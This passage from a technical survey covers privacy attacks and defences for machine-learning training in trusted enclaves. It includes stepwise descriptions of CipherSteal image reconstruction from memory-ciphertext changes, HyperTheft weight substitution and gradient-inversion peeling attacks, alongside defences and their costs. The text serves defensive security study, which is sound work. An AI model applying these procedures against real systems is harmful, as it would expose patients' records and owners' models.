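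**Oblivious RAM** is a general method for hiding accesses to any stored data. In Path ORAM, the most widely used version, the program keeps blocks of data in a tree and assigns each block to a random leaf. To read a block, it reads every node on the path from the root to that leaf, assigns the block to a new random leaf, and writes the path back. The host sees a random path each time, even if the program reads the same block repeatedly. The work per access grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

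Path ORAM was designed for a client that has private memory and stores its data on an untrusted server. In that memory, the client keeps a list of the tree leaf assigned to each block and a small buffer, the stash, for blocks that do not yet fit back into the tree. An enclave has no such private memory beyond its registers, because the host can also observe accesses to the enclave's own pages. The enclave therefore has to search the list and the stash obliviously too, which makes each access much slower.

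A system is doubly oblivious if it hides accesses both to storage outside the enclave and to memory inside it. Qu and colleagues credit the term to Oblix, a search index published in 2018. Earlier work had mostly hidden only accesses to outside storage.

### How OLIVE adds sparse gradients obliviously

Kato and colleagues designed two ways to add sparse updates without revealing positions. Their basic method scans the array of totals for every entry it receives, adding the value at the right position and writing back the existing number at the others. It needs to access only one number in each cache line, which makes it up to 16 times as fast as a complete scan. But for n participants who each send k entries of a model with d parameters, the work still grows as n × k × d.

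The second method uses sorting instead. In the example with three participants, it works as follows:

1. The enclave puts all six pairs in one list and adds a pair with value zero for each of the four positions. Every position now appears at least once, even if nobody sent it.
2. It sorts the ten pairs by position with a sorting network. Position 1 now has the values 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, position 2 has 0.6 and 0.0, position 3 has 0.0, and position 4 has 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0.
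3. It goes through the list once and keeps a running sum. While the position stays the same, it replaces the pair it has just passed with a dummy. When the position changes, it leaves the finished sum in place. Conditional moves make both cases look the same.
4. It sorts the list again, which moves the dummies to the end. The first four values, 0.3, 0.6, 0.0 and 0.9, are the totals.

If the third step used an ordinary branch, the host could see where each position's run of pairs ended. It would then know how many participants had sent each position, though not which ones.

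Suppose 100 participants each send 1% of a model with a million parameters. The scanning method makes about 63 billion writes, even when it touches only one number per cache line. The sorting method's two sorts need about 480 million comparisons, less than a hundredth as many operations. But in tests by Kato and colleagues, the sorting method was only about ten times as fast, because it jumps between distant parts of memory while the scan reads consecutive addresses. The sorting method took a few seconds for models of about a million parameters, and was more than ten times as fast as a method based on Path ORAM.

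With many participants and a small model, the order reversed. In a test with a 50,890-parameter model and 3,000 participants per round, the list took about 122 MB, more than the 96 MB that enclaves on the test machine could use. The processor had to keep swapping pages, and the sorting method took 290 seconds. When the enclave processed participants in groups of about 100, the time fell to about 10 seconds because each group fitted in the processor's 8 MB cache. Newer servers have far more protected memory, but smaller groups should still help because they fit in the cache.

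Kato and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee that lets the host see a noisy count of accesses to each position. Because a program can add fake accesses but can't remove real ones, it would have to add enough at every position to hide everything one participant sends. The number of fake accesses grows as k × d, or on the order of 10 billion in the example with a million parameters, which is more work than full obliviousness requires.

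OLIVE computes the same totals as ordinary addition, so the defence does not reduce the model's accuracy. Participants can still save bandwidth by sending sparse updates, which in the same example are about 80 KB each instead of 4 MB. The server does the extra work that the defence requires.

### TENNOR: hiding which neurons take part

Sparsification can also save computation within a single training program, by skipping neurons that are unlikely to respond to an input. This helps classifiers that need an output neuron for each of hundreds of thousands of labels, such as Wikipedia categories. Qu and colleagues took this technique from SLIDE, a program published in 2020, and designed TENNOR to hide which neurons it selects.

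Both programs choose neurons by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar lists of numbers in the same bucket. The version used here, winner-take-all hashing, takes a fixed random sample of eight positions in a list and records which one holds the largest number. The results from three to five such samples form a signature, and every signature has its own bucket. The program stores each neuron in the bucket that matches its weights. When an input arrives, the program computes the signature of the activations entering the layer and fetches the neurons in the matching bucket. Their weights are likely to resemble the activations, so they are likely to respond strongly.

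A single bucket misses many useful neurons, so SLIDE keeps up to 50 tables with different random samples. Qu and colleagues found a way to use only one. Their program also looks in neighbouring buckets, whose signatures it gets by replacing the largest number in a sample with the second or third largest. It changes up to three parts of the signature at a time. With K samples in the signature, the number of buckets it checks is

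1 + Σᵢ₌₁³ C(K, i) · 2ⁱ,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the K parts. This gives 27 buckets for K = 3 and 131 for K = 5. On four datasets, the accuracy stayed close to that of 50 tables, while the hash table took up about a fiftieth of the memory.

A batch of 32 inputs then goes through these steps:

1. For each input, the program lists the buckets it needs. The list always has the same length, and every request includes empty space for the 128 neurons that a bucket can hold.
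2. The program arranges all the requests from the batch in an oblivious hash table, which it builds with sorting networks.
3. It then reads every bucket in the layer in a fixed order. For each one, it checks a fixed number of requests and uses conditional moves to copy the bucket's contents into those that match. The host sees the program read all the buckets and can't tell which ones the inputs needed.
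4. The program trains on the copied neurons. Dummy neurons fill the unused places, and the program processes them in the same way as real ones.
5. Several inputs may have copies of the same neuron. The program sorts the copies by bucket, adds up their gradients, updates the weights, and writes the results back in another complete pass over the layer.

As training changes the weights, neurons no longer match their buckets, so the program periodically rebuilds the table with oblivious sorting. If more than 128 neurons belong in one bucket, the extra ones go to an overflow area and are not trained until the next rebuild. The overflow can affect accuracy but not what the host sees. Raising the limit to 512 changed the final accuracy by at most about 0.3% on the two datasets tested.

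### What TENNOR leaves public or unproved

Qu and colleagues prove their guarantee by showing that a simulator given only the public settings could produce an access trace that the host cannot distinguish from the real one. The host therefore learns nothing from the real trace beyond those settings.

The public settings include the architecture, the batch size, the number of training steps, and how many labels each example has. If the labels were diagnoses, the host would learn how many each patient had. The positions of non-zero inputs are public too, unless the owner adds the optional full scan of the input.

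The proof covers an abstract list of memory accesses but not timing. It assumes that the memory layout is public and that the host cannot choose how the program's threads interleave, although a real host schedules the virtual processors. Each thread's accesses are independent of the data, so the host might gain nothing by controlling the schedule, but the proof does not establish this.

Because the guarantee does not extend to the compiled program, Qu and colleagues wrote the basic oblivious operations in assembly language, which the compiler does not alter, and turned off compiler optimisation for the rest of the code. Turning off optimisation does not always prevent leaks, since the ReLU in TensorFlow for microcontrollers leaked only in the unoptimised build.

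### Is hiding the selection worth the cost?

Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with a version of SLIDE that keeps its neurons and hash tables in Path ORAM. Both ran in a TDX virtual machine on Google's cloud. The times in the table are for one batch of 32 inputs.

| Dataset | Output neurons | SLIDE with Path ORAM | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 seconds | 248 seconds | 14 to 37 times |
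| Part of Amazon-670K | 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 seconds | 696 seconds | 27 to 83 times |
| WikiLSHTC-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 seconds | 1,578 seconds | 157 to 470 times |

The paper's abstract reports speedups of 13 to 470 times, with the largest cutting a 208-hour run to about 26 minutes. That run processes only a single batch. One pass through all 1.8 million training documents in the largest dataset would take TENNOR an estimated 24,364 hours, or nearly three years. A pass through the smallest dataset would take about 30 hours.

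The speed-up is partly due to the choice of baseline, because the Path ORAM version uses only one thread and searches 50 hash tables instead of one. But that version also hides less than TENNOR, because SLIDE's own calculations remain visible, and hiding them would make it even slower. Qu and colleagues describe their figures as averages over 1,280 inputs, or 40 batches. At 208 hours per batch, 40 batches would take almost a year, so the figure for the largest dataset may be an extrapolation.

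Larger batches don't help. On the Amazon dataset, doubling the batch size to 64 made each batch take about five times as long and raised peak memory from 78 to 326 GB.

A more important missing comparison is with an ordinary dense layer, which computes every neuron for every input and is already oblivious if its activation functions have no branches. For the largest dataset, the output layer has 325,056 neurons with 128 weights each, or about 42 million in total. Training all of them on a batch of 32 takes about 4 billion multiplications across the forward and backward passes. TENNOR's optional input scan performs about 13 billion in 1.08 seconds on the same machine. At that speed, the dense layer would need about a third of a second, plus a little time for the softmax and the weight update. Even if it ran a hundred times slower, it would take about half a minute, compared with TENNOR's 26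 minutes.

Hiding the shortcut removes its advantage. SLIDE is fast because it reads only a few neurons, but to hide which ones, TENNOR has to read the whole layer for every batch. It also allocates space for 32 × 131 × 128 copies of neurons, about 537,000, which is more than the layer contains. Oblivious sorting takes most of the running time. Qu and colleagues did not time dense training, so this comparison is an estimate that needs testing, but an owner with a layer of this size should try the dense version first.

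## What can the host learn from encrypted memory itself?

Even a program with oblivious memory accesses has to write its results to memory, and on some machines the host can read the encrypted results. It cannot decrypt them, but it can check whether a write changed the ciphertext. This leak is known as the ciphertext side channel, and researchers have reconstructed training images from long sequences of these yes-or-no observations.

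### Why equal values give equal ciphertext

Plinius encrypts each saved model with fresh random vectors, but large encrypted memories do not, and *CipherSteal* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, a processor reads and writes memory in any order, so it must be able to decrypt each block on its own, which rules out methods that chain blocks together. Second, if every write used a fresh number, the processor would have to store that number. An eight-byte counter for every 64-byte cache line would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 64 GB for 512 GB of protected memory.

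Processors therefore encrypt each 16-byte block separately, using only a secret key and the block's physical address. For a block with contents m at address P, the ciphertext is

c = ENC(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P),

where ENC is AES encryption, ⊕ is exclusive-or, and T(P) is a mask computed from the address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If the program writes the same m to the same P twice, ENC receives the same input and c comes out the same. The reverse also holds, because AES under a fixed key never turns two different inputs into the same output. An unchanged ciphertext therefore proves that the contents did not change. At another address Q the mask is different, so the same value normally has a different ciphertext there.

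In a white paper for developers, AMD (2022) describes what a host could infer from the ciphertext. The host can see which blocks a program has modified. If it knows that the program wrote to a block but the ciphertext stayed the same, it can infer that the program wrote the old value again. If it knows that a block held zero at some moment, it can record the ciphertext and recognise a zero there later, and so build up a small dictionary. The dictionary lasts only until the virtual machine is started afresh, because the processor then generates new keys.

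### What a ReLU layer gives away

The output of a ReLU layer usually contains many zeros. Programs often fill an output buffer with zeros before using it, and writing a zero over a zero leaves the ciphertext unchanged. Take a layer of four neurons whose outputs, at four bytes each, share one 16-byte block:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Output | Block after the write | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
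| 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0 | Changed |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0 | Unchanged |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0, 0.7, 0, 2.1 | Changed |

A host that checks the block after every write learns that neurons 1 and 3 were inactive. If it checks only at the end, or if the program writes all four outputs with one vector instruction, it learns only that at least one neuron was active. How much the host learns depends on how often it can interrupt the program and how the compiler arranged the writes.

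Branch-free code does not stop a host that can read ciphertext. Grover and colleagues removed the leak in Torch's ReLU by making the program always write either a zero or the old value. The host can tell these two writes apart, so it recovers the same pattern that the branch used to reveal.

Oblivious programs have the same weakness. OLIVE's scanning method adds a value at one position and writes the existing numbers back at the others. On a machine where the host can read ciphertext, only the block at that one position would change, revealing the position the scan is meant to hide. AMD's white paper gives a similar example from cryptography, where a program swaps two values or leaves them in place depending on a secret bit. Sorting networks consist almost entirely of such conditional swaps.

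### How CipherSteal rebuilds an image

Yuan and colleagues designed CipherSteal to recover the pictures that a protected network processes. For each address, the host records a 1 or a 0 at every write, depending on whether the ciphertext changed. Together, these sequences form one trace per picture. A trace never contains the whole picture, because the network discards some detail before it writes an intermediate result, and each write reveals only one bit. CipherSteal therefore works in two steps, after some preparation.

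1. In preparation, the attacker sends its own pictures to the target network and records a trace for each. It uses these pairs to train a neural network that turns a trace c into a rough picture h.
2. It trains a second network, I, to do the opposite of restoration: given a sharp picture, I produces the rough version that the first network would have recovered.
3. It also trains an image generator, G, which turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray.
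4. During the attack, the host records the trace of an unknown picture and converts it to h. This is the first step of the recovery.
5. In the second step, it searches for the z that makes I(G(z)) as close as possible to h. The recovered picture is G(z), a realistic picture that would have left the same traces.

In the second step, the attacker searches for the picture x that maximises p(x | h), the probability of x given the rough picture. By Bayes' theorem, this is the same as maximising p(h | x) · p(x), where I supplies the first factor and G the second. Learning which details a network discards is easier than learning to restore them, because those details depend mostly on the network's task and not on the particular picture. For handwritten digits, the rough picture was good enough without this search.

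The attacker needs to be able to query the target and have pictures of the same general kind, but doesn't need to know the target's architecture or weights. Yuan and colleagues tested attackers with examples of every class the network handles, of only some classes, and of none. In one test of the last kind, the attacker had only healthy chest X-rays, while the target network diagnosed 14 diseases.

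The generator fills in whatever the trace lacks, so some details in a recovered picture may be invented. Yuan and colleagues inspected 500 recovered faces and found that caps or lettering had disappeared from some, because these are rare in photographs of faces and a face recognition network tends not to use them. A doctor's handwritten mark on a scan might disappear in the same way.

### The evidence from training and from inference

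Yuan and colleagues tested five datasets and what they count as 13 networks, built from six architectures. They report a success rate above 90% in about half of more than 100 settings. Their main measure is whether the target network makes the same prediction for the recovered picture as for the original. The table shows results for PyTorch, with traces from the forward pass.

| Pictures | Attacker's own pictures | Training inputs recovered | Users' inputs recovered (inference) | Expected by chance |
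|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | All ten digits | 82.1% | 66.8% | 10% |
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | Healthy patients only | 68.7% | 68.8% | 7% |
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | Seven of the diseases | 78.9% | 77.1% | 7% |
| Faces | Other people | 88.0% | 82.4% | 50% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | The same classes | 89.3% | 86.5% | 50% |
| Videos of six actions | The same actions by other people | 34.1% | 33.9% | 17% |

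The rows with a 50% baseline use an easier test. The networks in these rows output a list of numbers instead of a class, so a recovered picture passes if its output is closer to the original picture's output than a random picture's output is.

A stricter test measured how often the original was the closest match to the recovered picture among 100 pictures of the same class. Chance would give 1%. For training inputs in PyTorch, the rate was 70.7% for faces, and 58.8% for X-rays when the attacker had only healthy X-rays. The attack therefore recovers details of the individual as well as the class.

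The highest recovery rates in the paper come from networks that the compilers TVM and Glow had turned into standalone programs. On handwritten digits, an attacker with examples of all ten digits recovered 97 to 98% of both training pictures and users' pictures. But neither compiler supports the backward pass, so the "training inputs" here are training pictures that a compiled network processed in a forward pass. The figures are therefore strong evidence about inference but only indirect evidence about training. The direct evidence about training comes from PyTorch and TensorFlow, where the rates are lower.

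Yuan and colleagues also tested the backward pass in those two libraries. With the digits, the attack recovered 40.4% of training pictures from PyTorch's backward pass and 55.1% from TensorFlow's, compared with 82.1% and 70.5% from the forward pass. They attribute PyTorch's larger drop to the way it deletes intermediate results while it computes gradients, which leaves fewer repeated values to compare.

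In PyTorch and TensorFlow, the attack recovered training digits more often than users' digits. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised some of its training pictures. If so, training pictures would be harder to recover during the first pass through the data, when the network has yet to learn from them.

The attack is also harder to mount against a training job than the success rates suggest, because the attacker must first practise by sending queries to the network. It failed on networks that differed from the one the attacker had queried. It still worked after fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) had changed about 80% of the weights, but fine-tuning starts from a network that is already trained. If a hospital trains from random weights and answers no outside queries, the host has nothing to practise on. An ordinary query also runs no backward pass, so the attacker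 could not learn from queries what backward traces look like. Someone who contributes records to a pooled dataset could get around both problems, since the host would then see the traces of known records during training. Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

SEV-Step, the single-stepping tool for AMD machines, did not work with the firmware that Yuan and colleagues needed. For all but the largest networks, they instead used Intel Pin, which records a program's writes directly, to produce the trace SEV-Step would have given. They report that the two tools gave identical results on programs where both worked. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that such tests are not end-to-end attacks, because a real host would have to separate the network's writes from everything else the virtual machine writes.

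Two other results partly answer the objection. Yuan and colleagues attacked vision transformers, the largest networks tested, with CipherLeak, a tool that records only the last write to each memory page. With PyTorch, it recovered 66.7% of training digits and 65.6% of users' digits. In a separate test on compiled networks, they discarded 63 of every 64 writes and still recovered 83.4% of training digits from an early layer and 59.1% from a deep one.

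### Training a copy on the recovered pictures

A company may care more about its model than about the individual pictures used to train it. Yuan and colleagues used the target network to label the recovered training pictures, then trained a surrogate network on them. In one PyTorch test, the target classified the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had only pictures of the digits 5 to 9. The surrogate gave the same label as the target on 99.6% of test pictures. In a test with chest X-rays, where the attacker had only healthy scans, the figure was 82.1%.

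The surrogate was often better than one would expect from the individual pictures. Even a picture that the target classifies differently from the original is usually realistic enough to be useful for training. With TensorFlow, the forward pass yielded more pictures with the right prediction, but surrogates trained on its pictures agreed with the target only 89.6% of the time, compared with 97.3% for those trained on pictures from the backward pass.

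A surrogate also helps an attacker fool the target model. Yuan and colleagues altered X-rays slightly until the surrogate misclassified them, then sent them to the target. The target misclassified 97.5% of them, compared with 18.9% for an attack that didn't use a surrogate. Attempts to make the target call a diseased scan healthy succeeded only 12% of the time.

### HyperTheft and substitute weights

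The same group had earlier used this side channel to attack weights. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generates a new set of weights that does what the original does, which is possible because many different sets can do the same job. It does not try to recover the original weights, because a network has millions of them, the traces reflect only some, and a few wrong values can ruin the result.

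The attacker uses a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. To train it, the attacker builds many small tasks from its own data, such as telling cats from ships, and trains an ordinary network for each. The attacker then runs these networks and records their traces. The hypernetwork compresses each trace to 64 numbers and expands them into a full set of weights, which the attacker scores on how well they perform the task. After enough tasks, the hypernetwork can generate weights for a task it was not trained on.

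In the attack, the host records one run of the target network for a two-class problem, or at least k runs for k classes. It sends no queries and needs no examples from the target's classes. It only needs to know the kind of input, such as medical images, and whether the network outputs classes or numbers.

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights. On two-class problems, these reached 77 to 97% accuracy, while the original networks reached 90 to 98%. A copy with 77% accuracy is poor, since chance gives 50% and the copy makes at least twice as many errors as the original. In one ten-class test, a small surrogate reached only 68 to 73%. Generating 21 versions of the weights from the same traces and taking a majority vote raised this to 91 to 94%.

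The substitute weights also helped an attacker guess whether a given picture had been in the target's training set. The guesses were right 57 to 66% of the time, compared with 67 to 81% using the original weights and 50% by chance.

Most of HyperTheft's traces again came from Intel Pin. For vision transformers, the attack generated only the protected attention layers and treated the rest of the model as public. All of its tests were on inference, so applying it to training is an extrapolation. Because it requires no queries, it would suit a training job closed to outsiders better than CipherSteal would. The host could record traces when training pauses to test the model on held-out data.

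### Which machines let the host read ciphertext

The side channel requires deterministic encryption and a host that can read the ciphertext. Many processors meet only the first condition. Yuan and colleagues list AMD SEV, Intel TDX, SGX on newer servers and Arm's CCA as deterministic. Park and colleagues reply that HyperTheft is limited in practice to AMD, because even an administrator with root access cannot read an SGX enclave's ciphertext. They add that SGX on single-socket servers uses a non-deterministic mode, and that it is unclear how the deterministic mode on multi-socket servers is combined with SGX. Kisand and Randmets, however, describe the newer SGX encryption as deterministic. The dispute matters little for a software-only attack because, according to Intel's overview of SGX, reads from outside the enclave return a dummy page.

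| Platform | Encryption | Can host software read the ciphertext? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding | Deterministic | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding | Deterministic | No |
| Intel TDX | Deterministic | No |
| Intel SGX on newer servers | Disputed | No |
| Arm CCA | Deterministic | Hardware designed to prevent it |

Yan and colleagues describe TDX's block on outside reads of encrypted memory as mandatory, and *HyperTheft* reports that such reads return zeros. Someone with physical access could still capture ciphertext from the memory bus.

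AMD's position has changed. Its first remedy, available from the third generation of EPYC server processors, scrambles a virtual machine's register values each time the processor saves them to memory. That protects a cryptographic key held in a register, but not activations or gradients, which sit in ordinary memory. The 2022 white paper leaves the protection of ordinary memory to software developers.

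AMD added ciphertext hiding to its specification in September 2023. The feature stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. According to Yan and colleagues, it needs a fifth-generation EPYC processor and an optional DDR5 memory feature, the cloud company has to configure it, and the customer has to request it when starting the virtual machine. Linux support came later, and Christopherson was still handling the kernel patches in September 2025, in *Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding feature support*. When Yan and colleagues wrote their paper, hypervisors could still read the ciphertext of SEV-SNP machines on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds.

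In a February 2026 bulletin on SNPeek, the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, AMD wrote that ciphertext hiding addresses this leak on its Zen 5 processors. AMD also described all the side channels in that work as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. A data owner who rents an older AMD server should therefore assume that the host can read ciphertext.

### Comparing values at different addresses

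Two attacks from 2025 get around the address mask T(P), which is meant to prevent the host from comparing blocks at different addresses. AMD lets a hypervisor move a guest's pages because clouds need to rearrange memory, and the processor re-encrypts each page for its new address. In Relocate-Vote, the hypervisor moves many pages, one after another, to the same physical location. They are all encrypted with the same masks there, so equal blocks at the same position in the page have equal ciphertexts. The most common ciphertext at each position almost certainly encrypts zeros, and the host can use it to find the zeros in any other page it moves there.

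Yan and colleagues used this on a large language model with ReLU activations and extracted geographic information about the words in a prompt. They tested only inference, but the method may suit training because it works on values already in memory, so the host doesn't have to catch each write. A training program keeps its activations until the backward pass, which gives the host more time to move the pages and look for zeros. The host can detect zeros only when they fill a whole block, which holds four neighbouring activations at four bytes each. AMD confirmed the vulnerability and planned a feature update.

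*Heracles* (2025) uses the same ability to move pages to recover the contents of memory, including cryptographic keys and passwords, at first block by block and in some cases byte by byte. Nobody has applied it to a neural network, but an attacker might not need to, because a training program holds the key to its encrypted dataset in memory. Anyone who gets that key can read every record without reconstructing any images.

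### What software can do, and at what cost

Owners who cannot get ciphertext hiding have to make the stored values change on every write. AMD's white paper suggests several ways to do this. With padding, the program stores eight bytes of data beside an eight-byte counter or random number, so the block always changes. This doubles the memory, so the 112 GB of parameters, gradients and optimiser state for a 7-billion-parameter model would become 224 GB. With masking, the program combines each 128-byte stretch of data with a fresh 16-byte random number before storing it, and keeps the random number elsewhere. The same model would then need 126 GB. AMD notes that masking works best when a program writes and reads large blocks at once, as training programs usually do.

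*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that finds the instructions in an existing program that write secret data and replaces them with versions that mask it. The encryption stays deterministic, but the paper reports that the patterns no longer depend on secrets. The tool was tested on code already written to run in constant time. *CipherGuard* (2025), which does similar work in the compiler, puts the average overhead of Cipherfix's most efficient version at 2.4 to 16.8 times. If those factors applied to training, a ten-hour job would take between one and seven days. The slowdown could be larger, because nearly every write in a training program depends on the data, while a cryptographic program handles few secrets. Cipherfix may also need changes to work on neural networks, because according to *CipherSteal* it targets patterns in cryptographic code that they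 don't contain.

*Zebrafix* (2025) places changing values between pieces of data, much like AMD's padding. It was more secure than masking and ran much faster on cryptographic code, but it is hard to apply automatically with current compilers.

Neural networks also allow defences with less overhead, because they tolerate small errors. In both papers, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each intermediate result before storing it. Noise between 0 and 0.00001 would turn an output of 0.7 into one of about 170 neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and a zero into one of far more. Repeated values would then rarely give the same ciphertext. The noise would have to cover every operation that writes to memory, including plain copies. Yuan and colleagues did not measure its effect on accuracy or on the attacks in either paper.

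*CipherSteal* also suggests filling buffers with random values instead of zeros. The program would have to refill them before each use, or a neuron that output zero twice in a row would again write a zero over a zero. Even then, Relocate-Vote could still find the zeros after the program had written them. *CipherSteal* recommends fusing operations too, so that fewer results reach memory, but the paper's figures give little reason to rely on that. TVM fuses ReLU with the layer before it, which removes most collisions at that point, but the zeros reappear when the program rearranges its data for the next layer. The attack recovered 97.3% of users' digits from TVM, compared with 97.9% from Glow.

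## What leaks when activations or gradients leave the enclave?

Memory encryption protects a value only while it stays inside the enclave. Many training schemes send part of the work to a graphics processor or other machines outside the enclave, and the host can read whatever arrives there unencrypted. A single gradient can be enough to reconstruct a training record exactly.

### Why designers send work out

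Activations and gradients leave the enclave mainly for the sake of speed. Most of a training step consists of matrix products and convolutions, which a GPU computes far faster than the processor that runs an enclave. In the 2021 version of their DarKnight paper, Hashemi and colleagues timed the training of VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. On these linear operations, a GPU was 127 times as fast as an SGX enclave in the forward pass and 149 times as fast in the backward pass.

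That enclave had only 128 MB of protected memory and lost time swapping pages. Ge, Qu and colleagues found a smaller gap in a more recent test, reported in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Training entirely inside a processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on GPUs for language-model tasks, and about 20 times as long for CIFAR-10. Today's large models are impractical to train on one machine, let alone in its TEE, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026).

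Designers also split the work when the data belongs to several owners. Citadel gives each owner a separate enclave, partly because training in a single enclave slows down sharply with large batches. Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, in one enclave with 168 MB of protected memory. Training was 2.9 times slower than without SGX with small batches, but about 17 times slower with batches of 256.

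Some recent GPUs have their own TEE, but ordinary GPUs do not. *SpliTEE* (2026), which divides inference between a TEE and a GPU, therefore assumes that the service provider can see everything the GPU receives and computes.

### From a gradient back to a record

For one training example x, the gradient for the weights of neuron j in a linear layer is δⱼx, where δⱼ is the neuron's error signal. The gradient for its bias is δⱼ, so an attacker can recover x by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, without knowing the weights. For example, if the weight gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (3, −1).

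A batch gradient mixes the gradients of its examples. Suppose a second record, (1, 2), has an error signal of 0.3 at the same neuron. The summed weight gradient is (0.9, 0.4) and the summed bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (1.8, 0.8), which is neither record. Averaging instead of summing gives the same result, because it divides both gradients by the batch size.

An attacker who knows each example's error signals can still separate the records. Suppose the two signals at another neuron are 0.1 and −0.1, which makes its weight gradient (0.2, −0.3). Adding three times this gradient to the earlier one, (0.9, 0.4), cancels the second record and leaves (1.5, −0.5), which is 0.5 times the first record. From a layer with n neurons, the attacker can separate up to n examples this way, provided that no example's error signals are a linear combination of the others'.

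Activations can reveal just as much if the attacker knows the weights. Suppose two ReLU neurons have weights (1, 1) and (1, 2), no bias, and outputs 2 and 1. Then x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, so the input was again (3, −1). CalTrain sends activations out of the enclave but keeps the weights of the first layers inside, so its host cannot solve for the input directly.

### Gradient inversion on deep networks

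Reconstructing training data from gradients is called gradient inversion. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, according to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attacker knows the model and has the gradient g of a hidden example. Starting from a random guess, the attacker looks for a picture x and label y that minimise

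d(∇L(x, y), g),

where ∇L(x, y) is the gradient that the guess would produce and d measures how far apart two gradients are. The attacker computes this distance, adjusts the picture slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The 2019 code worked on simple networks such as LeNet with sigmoid activations. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to larger pictures and ResNets, partly by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

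These attacks weaken as batches grow. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports recovering all 8 pictures from a batch of 8, 15 of 16, 24 of 32, and 32 of 48. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that pictures are also harder to recover when they are larger, the network is more complicated or the model is better trained. Doubling the picture's resolution hurt the attack more than doubling the batch size. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) reports that recent attacks on text recover the original almost perfectly in some cases.

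Other attacks solve for the records instead of searching for them. They rely on a linear layer's gradient being the product of two smaller matrices, one of error signals and one of inputs. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses standard algebra to split the gradient into two such factors, which are correct except for an unknown square matrix with one row per record in the batch. ReLU makes about half the error signals zero, so the attacker looks for the matrix that produces those zeros.

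The strongest results come from Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. Their attack needs a network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. A neuron that only one example activates receives a gradient from that example alone, so the division above recovers the example exactly. The attack then continues:

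1. The attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron. Some results are real records and others are mixtures.
2. For each result, the attacker tries every possible label, runs the candidate through a copy of the model and compares the predicted bias gradient with the observed one. Only a real record with the right label matches.
3. The attacker computes the gradient that the confirmed records would produce and subtracts it from the total.
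4. Some neurons that two or more examples had activated now have only one left, so the attacker returns to the first step.

The table shows the average share of a batch that the attack recovered when the attacker only observed an unmodified network.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
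| Smartphone movement records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The attack recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records activate. In one batch of 256 pictures, it extracted 61 in five rounds and then stopped. In a medical dataset, the most exposed patients might therefore be those with rare conditions, whom a hospital would most want to protect.

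Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested only a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons and random starting weights. They leave convolutional first layers and updates that combine several training steps to future work. An attacker who could alter the network's biases beforehand recovered over 90% of batches of several hundred examples on many datasets, but attestation should prevent this if the enclave holds the parameters.

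Valadi and colleagues are much more reassuring about attacks of the 2019 type. They gave the attacker the labels and built a stronger attack than earlier ones, but still judged it improbable that an attacker could reconstruct pictures from modern image networks, even from the gradient of a single example. Only one of three object detectors was vulnerable, and only when participants trained it in inference mode. Their conclusion does not cover attackers with a pretrained image generator or attacks that solve for the records algebraically.

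The two results concern different networks, so both can be right. A small network trained on tables of patient data often starts with a fully connected layer, and its gradients should be protected as carefully as the records. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers jointly trained such a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient information, and the project was not extended. A large convolutional network trained with big batches is much harder to attack, but nobody has proved that its gradients are safe to publish.

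### How Slalom blinds its inputs

An enclave can use an untrusted GPU without showing it the data by adding a random mask to the input and removing the mask's effect from the result. This is called blinding. Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom to do this for inference:

1. Before any query arrives, the enclave generates a random vector r for each linear layer and computes u = rW.
2. When an input x arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
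3. The GPU returns (x + r)W.
4. The enclave subtracts u to get xW, applies the activation function and moves on to the next layer with a new mask.

Slalom rounds all values to whole numbers and calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. Modular arithmetic lets the mask hide the input completely, because every masked value is equally likely whatever the input was. With a modulus of 101, an input of 3 and a mask of 100 add up to 103, which becomes 2. If the weight is 4, the GPU returns 8. The enclave has already computed u = 100 × 4 = 400, which becomes 97. It subtracts 97 from 8 to get −89, which becomes 12, the correct product of 3 and 4.

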